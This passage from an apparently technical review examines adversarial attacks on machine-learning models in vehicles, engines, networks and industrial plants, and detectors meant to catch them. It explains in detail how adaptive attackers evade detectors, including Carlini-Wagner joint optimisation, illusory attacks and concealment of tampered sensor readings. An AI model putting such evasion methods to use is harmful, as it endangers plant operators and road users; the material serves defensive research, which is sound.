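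Another grouping method, DBSCAN, doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Using structural similarity alone, it separated the altered and unaltered images with at most one mistake. With the features from the image network, it left between 794 and 1,010 of the 1,194 images ungrouped.

Rožanec and colleagues value grouping methods because they might recognise a new attack without labelled examples. But both methods worked on collections that already contained altered images. Without an attack, k-means would still divide the images into two groups, and someone would have to work out whether the division indicated an attack.

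The altered images also looked different to the human eye. The researchers report no test of how the quality model responded to them, and they leave subtler attacks to future work. The study therefore supports using a simple image check against crude tampering with a fixed camera, but it gives little evidence about whether the check would stop a careful attacker.

### Choosing between two models

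A defending model that only rejects inputs leaves a gap where the protected model's output should be. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023), in *DODEM*, fill that gap with a second version of the protected model, which has been through adversarial training. In the notation used earlier, with g for the retrained version, the rule becomes:

> Use f(x) if D(x) accepts, and g(x) if it rejects.

The choice makes sense because retraining reduced errors on altered data by 40% on average but made the model noticeably worse on clean data.

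Their models predict how many more operating cycles a jet engine will last, using NASA's simulated C-MAPSS data. Each record includes readings from 21 sensors. The defending model learns only from clean data. It condenses a window of readings into 37 features, such as averages, measures of irregularity and the codes of an autoencoder, and flags a window that lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. This method, the local outlier factor, achieved an average F2 score of 89%, compared with 63% for an alternative. F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to recall:

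$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On one of the four datasets, the score was 78% when 1% of the test data were altered and 98% when 20% were. Gungor and colleagues conclude that rare attacks are harder to recognise. However, a detector that caught every attack and had a constant false positive rate of 1.4% would score 78% and 99% in the same two tests. The difference could therefore come entirely from precision, which falls as attacks become rarer.

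The paper's headline improvements in robustness, 64.6% over the ordinary model and 52% over the retrained one, are its best single cases. The paper measures robustness by the root-mean-square error of the predictions, so the first figure means that the error fell by 64.6%. Across the datasets and three attack methods, the average improvement was 21% to 49% over the ordinary model and 15% to 37% over the retrained one.

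Because the measure squares each error, a few bad predictions can dominate it. Suppose 99 predictions are wrong by 15 cycles and one altered input causes an error of 150. The overall error is 21.2 cycles. If D sends the altered input to a retrained model that is wrong by only 60 cycles, the overall error drops by 24%, to 16.1. The measure also gives overestimates and underestimates the same weight, although overestimating an engine's remaining life is more dangerous than sending it to the workshop early.

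Even the average gains are probably optimistic. The researchers report the detector's best score among several settings, measured on the test data, and the attacks targeted the prediction models without trying to evade D. Still, the design has an advantage for systems that need a continuous output, because they receive a prediction even when D is wrong, although it may be a poor one. A controller could use the same arrangement, but a retrained forecasting model's good results on recorded data don't show that a retrained controller is safe to switch to in the middle of a manoeuvre.

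### Does the object move as its label implies?

If an attacker makes a car's software classify the vehicle ahead as a pedestrian, the car may brake hard on a motorway. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a defending model that checks whether an object's movement conflicts with its label.

The protected system labels each object and draws a box around it in successive video frames. PercepGuard's recurrent neural network receives only the position, height and width of each box, and uses the sequence to predict the object's type. A person's box, for example, is usually tall and narrow and often stays near the edge of the picture as the car drives past. If the predicted type differs from the label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

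The defense doesn't examine the pixels, so it requires no knowledge of how an attacker altered them. It also requires no examples of attacks for training. But it can only check objects that the protected system detects. If an attack makes a vehicle disappear from that system's output, there is no label or sequence of boxes to compare, and the car may not brake at all.

Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on driving videos and found a false positive rate of 5% on real videos from the BDD100K dataset and 8% on simulated ones from CARLA. Each 40-second BDD100K video has about 80 tracked objects. If the 5% rate held for all of them, the detector would raise about four false alarms per video, or one every 10 seconds, and few drivers would accept a car that braked each time.

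The researchers found that five frames are enough for a decision and calculated that this takes 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second. But their test videos have only five frames a second, so five frames covered one second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m. Frames recorded closer together show less movement, so the network might need more than five.

### Attackers who know the check

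Attackers who didn't know about PercepGuard almost always failed. In the real videos, it caught at least 99.6% of the objects whose labels they had changed from car to person. Man and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who knew every parameter of PercepGuard and tried to change the label and the boxes together. This makes their study more informative than those of Cai, Rožanec and Gungor.

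In the simulated videos, PercepGuard also received the car's own speed and the object's relative speed. The table gives its detection rates against adaptive attackers:

| Test data | What the attacker could alter | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos, boxes only | A 20 × 20 pixel patch | 98.74% |
| Real videos, boxes only | A 60 × 60 pixel patch | 85.67% |
| Real videos, boxes only | More than half of the picture | 42.35% |
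| Simulation, boxes and speeds | A 60 × 60 pixel patch | 99.35% |
| Simulation, boxes and speeds | The patch and the lidar (laser distance sensor) | 97.88% |
| Simulation, boxes and speeds | The patch and the speed sensor | 85.26% |
| Simulation, boxes and speeds | The patch and both sensors | 72.74% |

The abstract combines the best figures from two datasets, a 5% false positive rate on the real videos and a 99% detection rate against adaptive attacks in the simulation. Man and colleagues also credit the speed data with raising detection from 86% to 99%, but those two figures come from different datasets too, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the speeds.

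The pattern within the simulation is more reliable. Knowing the car's own speed helps because a pedestrian can't stay directly in front of a car doing 60 km/h. This protection fails if the attacker can also falsify the speed, which removes the contradiction.

The team then drove two vehicles around a car park and a campus street and displayed misleading images with a monitor or a projector. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both failures happened at about 2 mph (3 km/h), which is a normal speed for a pedestrian and slow enough that a sudden stop would do little harm. The road tests included adaptive attackers, but only with the smallest patch size, which was also the size PercepGuard handled best in the simulated tests on real videos.

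Other groups have obtained lower scores. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which describes a rival defence, reports an F1 of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences. PercepGuard's original results would give about 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and harmless objects. The rival defence's developers had a reason to prefer their own method, though they also report that suitable sequences were hard to produce.

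Attacks designed to keep an object's movement plausible are a greater problem. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack on camera-guided drones and reports that it can get past current defences based on consistency checks. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes. That attack shifted the bounding boxes slightly without changing the labels, and PercepGuard was never meant to detect such shifts. A high detection rate for false labels therefore doesn't imply a high rate for false positions, even though both can make a vehicle move dangerously.

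### Checking more of the scene

Later designs require an attacker to keep more things consistent. *VOGUES* (2024), by Muller, Man and colleagues from the PercepGuard team, checks an object's parts as well as its movement. It uses pose-estimation software to identify the parts, then tests whether they fit the label. For instance, a vehicle labelled as a person should lack arms and legs. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, also combines several kinds of reasoning to find false labels, and aims to do so fast enough for a moving vehicle.

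*AD$^2$* (2026) applies the idea to end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images into driving decisions without a separate step that lists the objects. Without labels or boxes to check, the detector compares images instead. Images from neighbouring cameras should be consistent where their views overlap, and successive frames from one camera should change smoothly. An attack that alters one camera's image may make it inconsistent with its neighbours' images, and an attack that changes from frame to frame may make the sequence less smooth.

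The detector in *AD$^2$* learns these relations from labelled examples, so it may detect unfamiliar attacks less reliably, as the trained classifiers for network traffic and water treatment did. A fixed alteration that affects all the cameras consistently would probably be the hardest to detect.

For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the simulated brake, a defending model can monitor the output instead. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes detectors that learn the statistical properties of a controller's normal action sequences and flag unusual ones. Such a detector can work without interpreting the camera images. However, it can flag an attack only after the controller has chosen several actions, and the vehicle may already have carried out some of them. It will also miss attacks that keep the actions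 statistically normal.

The survey also covers detectors that examine the controller's inputs. Xiang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which reduces data to a few main directions of variation, to detect altered inputs to a robot's path planner. According to the survey, the detection rate stayed high as the strength of the alteration varied. Another method is designed to separate the rapid fluctuations that an attack adds from the slower changes in the robot's surroundings. This could work well in a calm warehouse but badly for a car in heavy rain, where harmless inputs also fluctuate rapidly.

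### Protecting one model can redirect the attack

Each of these studies protects a single model, but an attacker usually cares about what the vehicle does, not which model is wrong. Choi and colleagues describe a vehicle as a state machine, with states such as "keeping lane", "slowing" and "stopped", and actions that move the vehicle from one state to another. Different models may influence the choice of action in each state.

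Their attacker knows the state machine and wants the vehicle to reach a particular state as soon as possible. In each state s, the attacker picks a desired action a† and tries to deceive the models into choosing it. The probability that the vehicle moves to state s′ is:

$$\tilde{T}(s,a^\dagger,s') = \alpha_{s,a^\dagger}\,\mathbf{1}[T(s,a^\dagger)=s'] + (1-\alpha_{s,a^\dagger})\sum_{a} P(a\mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[T(s,a)=s']$$

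Here α is the probability that the deception succeeds, T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and P(a | s) is the probability that the vehicle would choose action a without an attack. The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first part of the formula covers a successful attack, and the second covers a failed one, after which the vehicle behaves as usual.

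Take a car with three states: keeping lane, slowing and stopped. The attacker wants it to stop on a motorway. All the numbers here are invented:

| Current state | Action the attacker wants | Model to deceive | α | Normal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | Emergency stop | Obstacle detector | 0.50 | 0 |
| Keeping lane | Slow down | Speed-sign reader | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Slowing | Stop | Distance estimator | 0.50 | 0.10 |

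Otherwise, the car keeps its lane or returns to keeping it. By the formula, an attack on the obstacle detector stops the car with a probability of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.50 per step, so an attacker who repeats it needs about 2.0 steps on average.

Now suppose engineers add a defending model that cuts the success rate against the obstacle detector from 0.50 to 0.05. The direct attack would then take about 17 steps. But the attacker can deceive the speed-sign reader instead, which slows the car with a probability of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.608. From there, an attack on the distance estimator stops it with a probability of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55, and otherwise the car returns to its lane. If E is the average number of steps from keeping lane and E′ the number from slowing, then

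$$E = 1 + 0.392E + 0.608E', \qquad E' = 1 + 0.45E$$

which gives E ≈ 4.8. A test of the obstacle detector alone would report a 90% reduction in successful attacks, while the attacker would need only 2.4 times as long to stop the car.

The value of each defence depends on which other routes are open to the attacker. Protecting only the distance estimator would have achieved almost nothing, because the attacker already prefers the direct route. If engineers reduce the attack's success rate to 0.05 for both the obstacle detector and the distance estimator, the attacker needs about 18 steps.

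Choi and colleagues make the same point with a car whose state machine has six states. While the car keeps its lane, the best attack can depend on how easily the attacker could deceive models that the car uses only when slowing or parking. The car's driving style also matters. A car that tends to overtake obstacles may drive around a fake one, whereas a more cautious car slows down. They therefore suggest that engineers might redesign the state machine as well as harden the models, but they leave how to do so for future work.

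The analysis is preliminary. It uses assumed probabilities and lets the attacker retry indefinitely without consequences. With a defending model in place, a failed attempt might set off an alarm and end the attack, so the numbers of steps in the example are probably too favourable to the attacker.

An alarm can also help the attacker, since the vehicle's response to it is another transition in the state machine. If the vehicle stops whenever its defending model raises an alarm, an attacker can stop it on a motorway by setting off the alarm.

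## Can an attacker fool both models at once?

To stay hidden, an attacker must also evade the defending model. Most of the detection rates given so far are for attackers who didn't know this model existed and so didn't try to evade it.

### One more condition to satisfy

An attacker who knows D can search for a small change that makes f's output wrong and that D accepts. For one of the detectors they attacked, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, wrote both requirements into a single quantity for the attacker to minimise:

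$$\|x' - x\|^2 + c\left[\ell_f(x') + \ell_D(x')\right]$$

The first term measures the size of the change. The term ℓ_f becomes zero once f gives the output the attacker wants, and ℓ_D once D accepts the input. The constant c sets how much these two terms count relative to the size of the change. Without a defending model, the attacker minimises the same expression without ℓ_D. If D is a neural network, its gradient is as easy to compute as f's, so the attacker needs no new method.

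The two-sensor tank detector shows the effect. It raises an alarm when 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 is above zero, and the true readings during the overflow are 0.80 for level and 0.60 for outflow. Shifting each by 0.06, to 0.74 and 0.66, turns the alarm off. A defending model that rejects any reported outflow above 0.62 would catch this forgery, but an attacker who knows the limit can report an outflow of 0.62 and a level of 0.71. The detector's score is then 2.84 − 1.86 − 1 = −0.02, so the alarm stays off, and the defending model accepts the readings. The largest change to a reading rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

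With D in place, the attack had to be 50% larger, which may or may not matter in a given plant. D would have stopped the attack only if no readings within the attacker's reach met both conditions. A test with an attacker who doesn't know about D measures how often altered inputs pass D by accident, so it gives little evidence of whether inputs that meet both conditions exist.

### Ten detectors before and after the attack adapted

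Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They considered an attacker who was unaware of the detector, one who knew all its parameters, and one who knew its design and training method but had no access to the finished detector.

In the first test, an attacker who didn't know about the detector used the Carlini-Wagner method, which is stronger than the attacks in many of the original tests. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against it than their designers believed. When the attack took the detector into account, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

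The clearest case is a detector by Gong and colleagues, a separate classifier trained on clean and altered images. It recognised altered digits with 98% accuracy when the attacker was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then treated the digit classifier and the detector as one network with eleven possible outputs, the ten digits and "altered", and attacked it with a standard method. Every attempt fooled both models, and the average change to an image, measured as overall distance, grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

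Four other detectors fared as follows:

| Design | Images | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Evaded after the attack adapted | Increase in the change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "altered" class in the protected model | Digits | 98.5% | 100% | 10% |
| Classifier on the protected model's layers | Photographs | 81%, with 28% false positives | Completely | 34% |
| Density of similar training data | Digits | Most (no figure given) | Successfully | 86% |
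| Disagreement between randomised runs | Digits | 75% | 98% | 80% |

Debicha and colleagues based their detectors for network traffic on an existing design, a classifier attached to the protected model's layers. In earlier tests on photographs, the original classifier caught 99% of those altered by simpler attacks, but it did much worse against the Carlini-Wagner method, as did some of their detectors.

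Keeping the detector secret helped little. In one experiment, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half, and gave the attacker only the first detector. When the detectors read the classifier's internal layers, images altered to fool the first also evaded the second 84% of the time. Making the alterations 28% larger raised this to 98%.

One detector worked because of a peculiarity of MNIST digit images, not a general property of attacks. It looked for unusual values in the directions in which digit images normally vary least. These were mostly the pixels around the border, which are almost always black in a genuine MNIST image and slightly lighter in an altered one. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and photographs showed no such difference. The SWaT classifiers that seem to have relied on wrongly switched pumps may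 have had the same weakness.

These results all concern images, in which an attacker can adjust every pixel. An attacker who controls three sensors in a plant has far less freedom. The experiments also show only that ten particular detectors failed, so a better one might still succeed.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector can be converted into a hardened classifier, so detection is harder than it looks.

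He treats f and D as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust at distance ε for an input x if it labels x correctly and if, for every altered version within distance ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects. From such a system, anyone can build a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the system on the input received. If it returns a label, use that label.
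2. If it rejects, search within distance ε/2 of the received input for any point that the system accepts, and use the label of that point.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved the input by at most ε/2. Call the true input x and the received one x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search always finds an accepted point within ε/2 of x̂, because x is such a point. The search may find a different point x′ first, but x′ and x are each within ε/2 of x̂, so x′ is within ε of x. Since the system accepts x′, its robustness ensures that the label is correct.

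The proof works for any proper distance measure, including the number of sensors an attacker has altered. So if a detector is robust to four altered sensors, correct classification is possible with two altered sensors.

A hypothetical tank has five gauges that each report "full" or "not full" and always agree unless someone tampers with them. The system accepts a set of reports only if all five match. It can detect up to four altered gauges, because at least one true report will disagree with the false ones. Suppose the tank is full and an attacker flips two gauges. The system rejects the reports, and the classifier searches for an acceptable set that differs from them in at most two places. "All full" is two changes away and "all not full" is three, so the classifier correctly answers "full". In this case, Tramèr's construction is a majority vote. If the attacker flips three gauges, the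 vote gives the wrong answer, although the system still rejects the reports.

If a defense can detect any two altered sensors, the correct output must be recoverable when any one sensor gives a false reading. This requires spare information in the plant. If the output depends on the level in a tank, and only the tank's level sensor reveals that level, no defending model can detect every alteration of two sensors.

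The proof does not supply a usable classifier, because nobody knows how to do the search in the second step efficiently for a neural network. Even a crude version of the search grows quickly. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, and if each has 100 possible values, there are about 13 million ways to change two readings and more than 10¹⁶ ways to change five. So a robust detector could exist while every practical classifier remained weak. Tramèr doubts that this gap explains much, because the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

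He then used the proof to check published claims. According to one claim, a detector for photographs would either classify an image correctly or reject it 75% of the time, against changes of up to 2.9 in overall distance. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

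This makes the 12 claims implausible but does not refute them. One of them could be a breakthrough that its designers overlooked. Tramèr considers it more likely that the tests were too easy, because most used fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors. His comparison of defences with mathematically guaranteed performance also supports his view. A guaranteed classifier achieved 39% at one distance, and a guaranteed detector achieved 37% at twice that distance, almost exactly as the proof predicts.

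One claim in his survey had a simpler problem, because it covered changes larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can replace a picture of a 3 with a genuine picture of a 7, which contains no trace of an attack.

### A limit that applies to every detector

How much trace an attack leaves is measurable, and it sets a limit on every detector. Let P be the probability distribution of clean data and Q the distribution of attacked data. A detector amounts to a set A of inputs that set off its alarm. Its false positive rate is P(A), and its miss rate, the share of attacked inputs that pass quietly, is 1 − Q(A). Adding the two gives

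$$P(A) + 1 - Q(A) = 1 - \left[Q(A) - P(A)\right] \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The inequality holds for every set A, so it applies to a neural network, a rule checker and a human operator.

Suppose a pump is running in 50% of clean records and 60% of attacked ones, and a detector receives only the pump's state in a single record. The total variation distance between the two distributions of pump state is 0.1, so the detector's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 0.9. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% must miss at least 89% of the attacked records.

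More data can help. Over 100 independent records, the distance between the two cases grows to about 0.68, so the error rates could add up to as little as 0.32. Methods such as CUSUM collect evidence over time for this statistical reason. Records taken a second apart are far from independent, so a real plant would need much longer than 100 seconds.

The limit depends on which data D receives. Adding a sensor that the attacker can't alter may increase the distance between P and Q, but training a larger network on the same readings doesn't change that distance. An attacker could exploit the limit by choosing alterations that keep Q close to P.

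### Attacks that keep the statistics normal

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) designed attacks based on this principle against controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker alters what the controller observes to try to reduce the controller's reward, but must keep the sequence of observations and actions over a whole run statistically close to a normal one. They measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, like total variation, is zero when two distributions are identical.

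Their smallest example has two starting states, and the controller needs to choose a different action in each. The system starts in the first state a third of the time and in the second two-thirds of the time. A conventional attacker always reports the wrong state, so the controller always chooses the wrong action. But the first state then appears in two-thirds of the reports instead of one-third, and anyone who counts the reports will notice.

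An illusory attacker lies every time the system starts in the first state but only half the time when it starts in the second. The first state then appears in ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ of the reports, which matches how often it actually occurs. The controller is still wrong two-thirds of the time, and no analysis of the reports can reveal the attack. To stay hidden, the attacker has to report a third of the starts truthfully, so the controller's average reward falls from 1 to 1/6, compared with 0 under the conventional attack.

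Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested attacks on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and making a one-legged and a two-legged robot run. They gave the controllers an anomaly detector trained on normal runs, with a CUSUM test set to a false positive rate of 3%. It caught conventional attacks almost every time and illusory attacks very rarely. Without a detector, the conventional attacks did more damage. When the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure, the illusory attacks did the most damage on average.

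In one study, ten people watched videos of the cart and the pendulum. They usually recognised conventional attacks as suspicious, but they were about as likely to accept an illusory attack as a normal run. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

One version of the attack is undetectable in theory. The attacker gives the controller a false but plausible first observation, then simulates how the system would respond to each of the controller's actions. The controller is in effect operating a simulated system that behaves correctly. This goes further than replaying old readings, which can't respond to new commands. But the attacker must control all the observations in the feedback loop, have an accurate model of the system, and practise against the controller beforehand. An engineer with one trustworthy sensor outside that loop could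 compare the simulated system with the real one. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the observation channels and the hardware as well as improving detectors.

Their results also show that the hardening methods they tested did little against large alterations. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to a controller's observations to make it less sensitive to small changes, improved performance under attack by 61% on average when the alterations were small, but by only 15% when they were four times as large. Adversarial training improved it by 10% for the small alterations and 8% for the large ones. A detector is therefore most needed against large alterations, but illusory attacks can make these hard to detect.

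### Traffic that resembles real traffic

The most recent test of this idea on network intrusion detectors, NetDiffuser (Kumar and colleagues, March 2026), uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. NetDiffuser adds noise to a traffic record, then removes it step by step. At each step it also shifts certain values to fool the intrusion detector, and the remaining steps make the record look more like ordinary traffic again. It shifts only values that depend weakly on the others, between 16 and 30 of them depending on the dataset.

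Kumar and colleagues tested two defending models: MANDA, which checks whether the verdict fits the data, and Artifact, which combines the density test and the randomised runs that Carlini and Wagner had evaded separately in 2017. The measure is AUC, for which 1 is perfect separation of altered and clean records and 0.5 is guessing. The table compares the plain gradient-sign attack with NetDiffuser's version of it, on an intrusion detector with one hidden layer:

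| Dataset | Artifact, plain attack | Artifact, NetDiffuser | MANDA, plain attack | MANDA, NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.9985 | 0.5021 | 0.9181 | 0.7579 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.9902 | 0.5254 | 0.8898 | 0.8579 |
| CICDDoS2019 | 0.9410 | 0.6324 | 0.9928 | 0.9221 |

Artifact dropped from nearly perfect to no better than guessing on two of the three datasets. MANDA held up much better, and its largest loss in AUC was 0.267. The paper's abstract says the loss was "at least 0.267", but the results contain many smaller losses. In one test, MANDA did very slightly better against NetDiffuser than against the plain attack.

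Without filtering, NetDiffuser's records also did less harm than the plain attack's. On UNSW-NB15, the plain attack cut the intrusion detector's accuracy from 89% to 16%, while NetDiffuser cut it to 66%. With MANDA filtering the traffic, NetDiffuser did more harm, with accuracy at 47% compared with 62% under the plain attack. MANDA therefore lowered accuracy under NetDiffuser from 66% to 47%, presumably because it rejected many records that the intrusion detector would have classified correctly. On CICIDS2017, accuracy after filtering was nearly the same under the plain attack (71%) and NetDiffuser (70%). As with the illusory attacks, the attacker does less damage in exchange for being harder to detect, and in some settings gains little.

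These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because NetDiffuser computes its changes against the intrusion detector alone. It evades the defending models only by producing realistic records. An attack that also included MANDA's two scores in its search would be a harder test.

Tailoring such an attack takes little computing time. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, the diffusion models trained in 18 to 53 minutes, and NetDiffuser then produced 2,000 altered records in half a minute to 23 minutes. MANDA took 50 minutes to check 2,000 records, or 1.5 seconds each, so this implementation couldn't keep up with a plant that sends one record a second. An attacker would find it harder to obtain the protected model, or a good copy of it, and to produce real traffic with the right properties. NetDiffuser avoids the second problem because it alters tables of traffic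 statistics instead of sending packets.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* that attackers can overcome these obstacles, at least against an intrusion detector on its own. They altered the traffic itself and assumed the attacker couldn't see the detector's parameters or verdicts. In half of their test cases, more than 97% of the malicious traffic got past Kitsune, a leading intrusion detector at the time. Removing the features that an attacker could manipulate most easily cut the evasion rate by more than half in most cases.

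*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who builds an imitation of the target's network of connected devices, trains a substitute detector on its traffic, and then adjusts the timing, number and size of packets until the substitute is fooled. The altered traffic also evaded the real detectors. The paper reports that an added defending model caught most of this traffic, but that model was built to recognise this particular attack. Gong's detector also did very well until someone designed an attack that took it into account.

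### Would several defending models be harder to fool?

A common response to these results is to use more than one defending model. If three models each miss 10% of altered inputs, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000 altered inputs. That is a large improvement against an attacker who doesn't know about the defending models.

However, an attacker who can test inputs in private needs only one that passes all three models. Trying 1,000 random alterations gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a search that follows the gradients should be much faster. Each additional model adds one more term to the attacker's formula. The attacker's success depends on whether the regions that the models wrongly accept overlap, which can't be determined from their separate detection rates.

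False alarms also add up when detectors are combined. Carlini and Wagner tested a chain of classifiers, each attached to a different layer of the protected model, that rejected an image if any classifier did. The first classifier caught 62% of altered digits but also rejected 37% of genuine ones. The whole chain rejected 92% of genuine digits and 98% of genuine photographs. Tramèr cites a 2017 study by He and colleagues, *Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*.

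An ensemble is more promising when its members depend on different information, which Debicha's serial detectors do not. For example, an attacker may need access to two separate systems to deceive both a model that checks network timing and one that checks water levels.

### Does randomness help?

If a defending model behaves slightly differently each time it runs, an attacker can't compute an input for one fixed target. The most successful of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested used this approach. It ran the protected network 30 times on each image, switching off a random selection of units each time, a technique called dropout. Genuine images usually received the same label every time, while altered ones often didn't.

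The first adapted attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. A second attack searched for changes that would fool many randomly reduced copies of the network at once, and it evaded the detector 98% of the time. Testing only the first attack would have made the defence look fairly robust. Tramèr also warns that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

On photographs, the attacker had to make a change about five times as large as for the unprotected network, though it was still invisible to a person. Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". A factor of five could matter more in a plant. If an attacker had to shift a tank level by 5% instead of 1%, the shift might break a hand-written rule or show up on an operator's trend line. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to sensor readings.

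MANDA's boundary test resembles the dropout detector, but it adds noise to the input instead of switching off units. An attacker who searches for changes that still work when noise is added might therefore get past this half of MANDA, but would still have to satisfy the other half.

### Training against an opponent that adapts

The third reply is to let the defence practise against an attacker who learns. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, did this in a digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular plant closely. An automated attacker changes valve positions and pump speeds by trial and error. Its reward has the same structure as the two-model search:

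$$R = w_1 \times \text{disruption} - w_2 \times \text{detection score}$$

The weights w₁ and w₂ balance damage against stealth. The detection score is the highest alarm score from three anomaly detectors: a recurrent network, an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest. The attacker therefore has to keep all three scores low at once.

In each round, the attacker trains against the current detectors. The detectors then retrain on a mixture of 50% normal data, 20% new attacks, 10% variations on those attacks and 20% attacks from earlier rounds.

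On the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, the results were:

| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Delay before | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed data | 0.73 | 0.93 | 450 s | 65 s |
| Stealthy attack found by the automated attacker | 0.65 | 0.89 | More than 1,200 s | 210 s |

One of the attacks it found shows why the original detectors struggled. The attacker slowly increased the flow of coolant to the reactor over 90 minutes, which looked like ordinary drift, and then sharply moved two valves at once. Neither step seemed alarming by itself, but together they caused a cascading failure.

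The study also provides some evidence that combining different detectors is not enough without repeated training against a capable opponent. Without that training, all three detectors together had an F1 of 0.65 on the stealthy attack, the same as the baseline. With it, they reached 0.89. Combining different designs helped after this training, as F1 fell to 0.82 without the recurrent network and to 0.80 without the autoencoder.

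Malikussaid and Sutiyo acknowledge the main objection, that the detectors had trained on the attacks in the test. They reply that the aim is a process that keeps finding and closing gaps, so a score on a fixed set of attacks is irrelevant. The reply is fair as a description of the method, and the coolant attack is the kind of weakness that engineers would want to find in a simulation first. But the reply doesn't show that the finished detectors would resist a new attacker. Testing that would require freezing the detectors, training a new attacker against them, and measuring how much damage it could do before an alarm.

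Hu and colleagues came closer to such a test by using attack runs that their detector hadn't trained on, but the same automated attacker produced them. In both studies, the automated attacker can discover only what its rewards and permitted actions allow, and a human attacker may find a move the designers left out.

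## Does the physics of the plant make deception harder?

Physical laws link a plant's readings to one another. The water level in SWaT's first tank rises by about 0.2 mm a second as the tank fills, so if an attacker freezes the reported level at 700 mm for five minutes, the level calculated from the flow readings will reach about 760 mm. To hide the difference, the attacker has to falsify the flow readings as well, and these may then conflict with readings from the next tank.

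*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) describes three kinds of consistency that a detector can check. Spatial consistency means different sensors' readings agree at a given moment, and temporal consistency means each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones. Statistical consistency means a sensor's readings keep their usual average, spread and noise. An attacker who controls only some of the sensors has to make the false readings fit the true ones in all three respects throughout the attack.

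Some evidence supports this argument. BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 readings, includes attacks that its designers concealed by replaying old data for some sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai report that their detector could still find such attacks, because related sensors whose data wasn't replayed gave unusual readings.

### Hiding an attack by altering a few readings

A more careful attacker would choose false readings that fit the untouched ones. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests how many readings such an attacker needs to control. In its scenario, the attacker has already disturbed the plant, for example by switching a pump. The attacker then alters readings on their way from the PLCs to the supervisory computer, which passes them to the detector. The PLCs still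 receive the true readings.

The detector is an autoencoder that averages its squared reconstruction error over all the readings and over a short period. Without concealment, it flagged 60% of the attack records on BATADAL and 68% of those on WADI, where it used 82 readings. The false positive rate was 1% on each.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding an attack. A replay attacker sends readings from the same time on an earlier day. The white-box attacker knows the detector and looks for normal-looking values that reduce its error. The black-box attacker has only recordings of normal operation, and uses them to train a separate autoencoder that makes abnormal readings look normal. The table gives the detection rates:

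| Data | Readings altered | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL | 25 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| BATADAL | 10 | 78% | 22% | 35% |
| BATADAL | 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| BATADAL | 2 | 73% | 52% | 55% |
| WADI | All 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI | 40 | 79% | 7% | 40% |
| WADI | 10 | 65% | 8% | 32% |
| WADI | 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| WADI | 2 | 49% | 25% | 29% |

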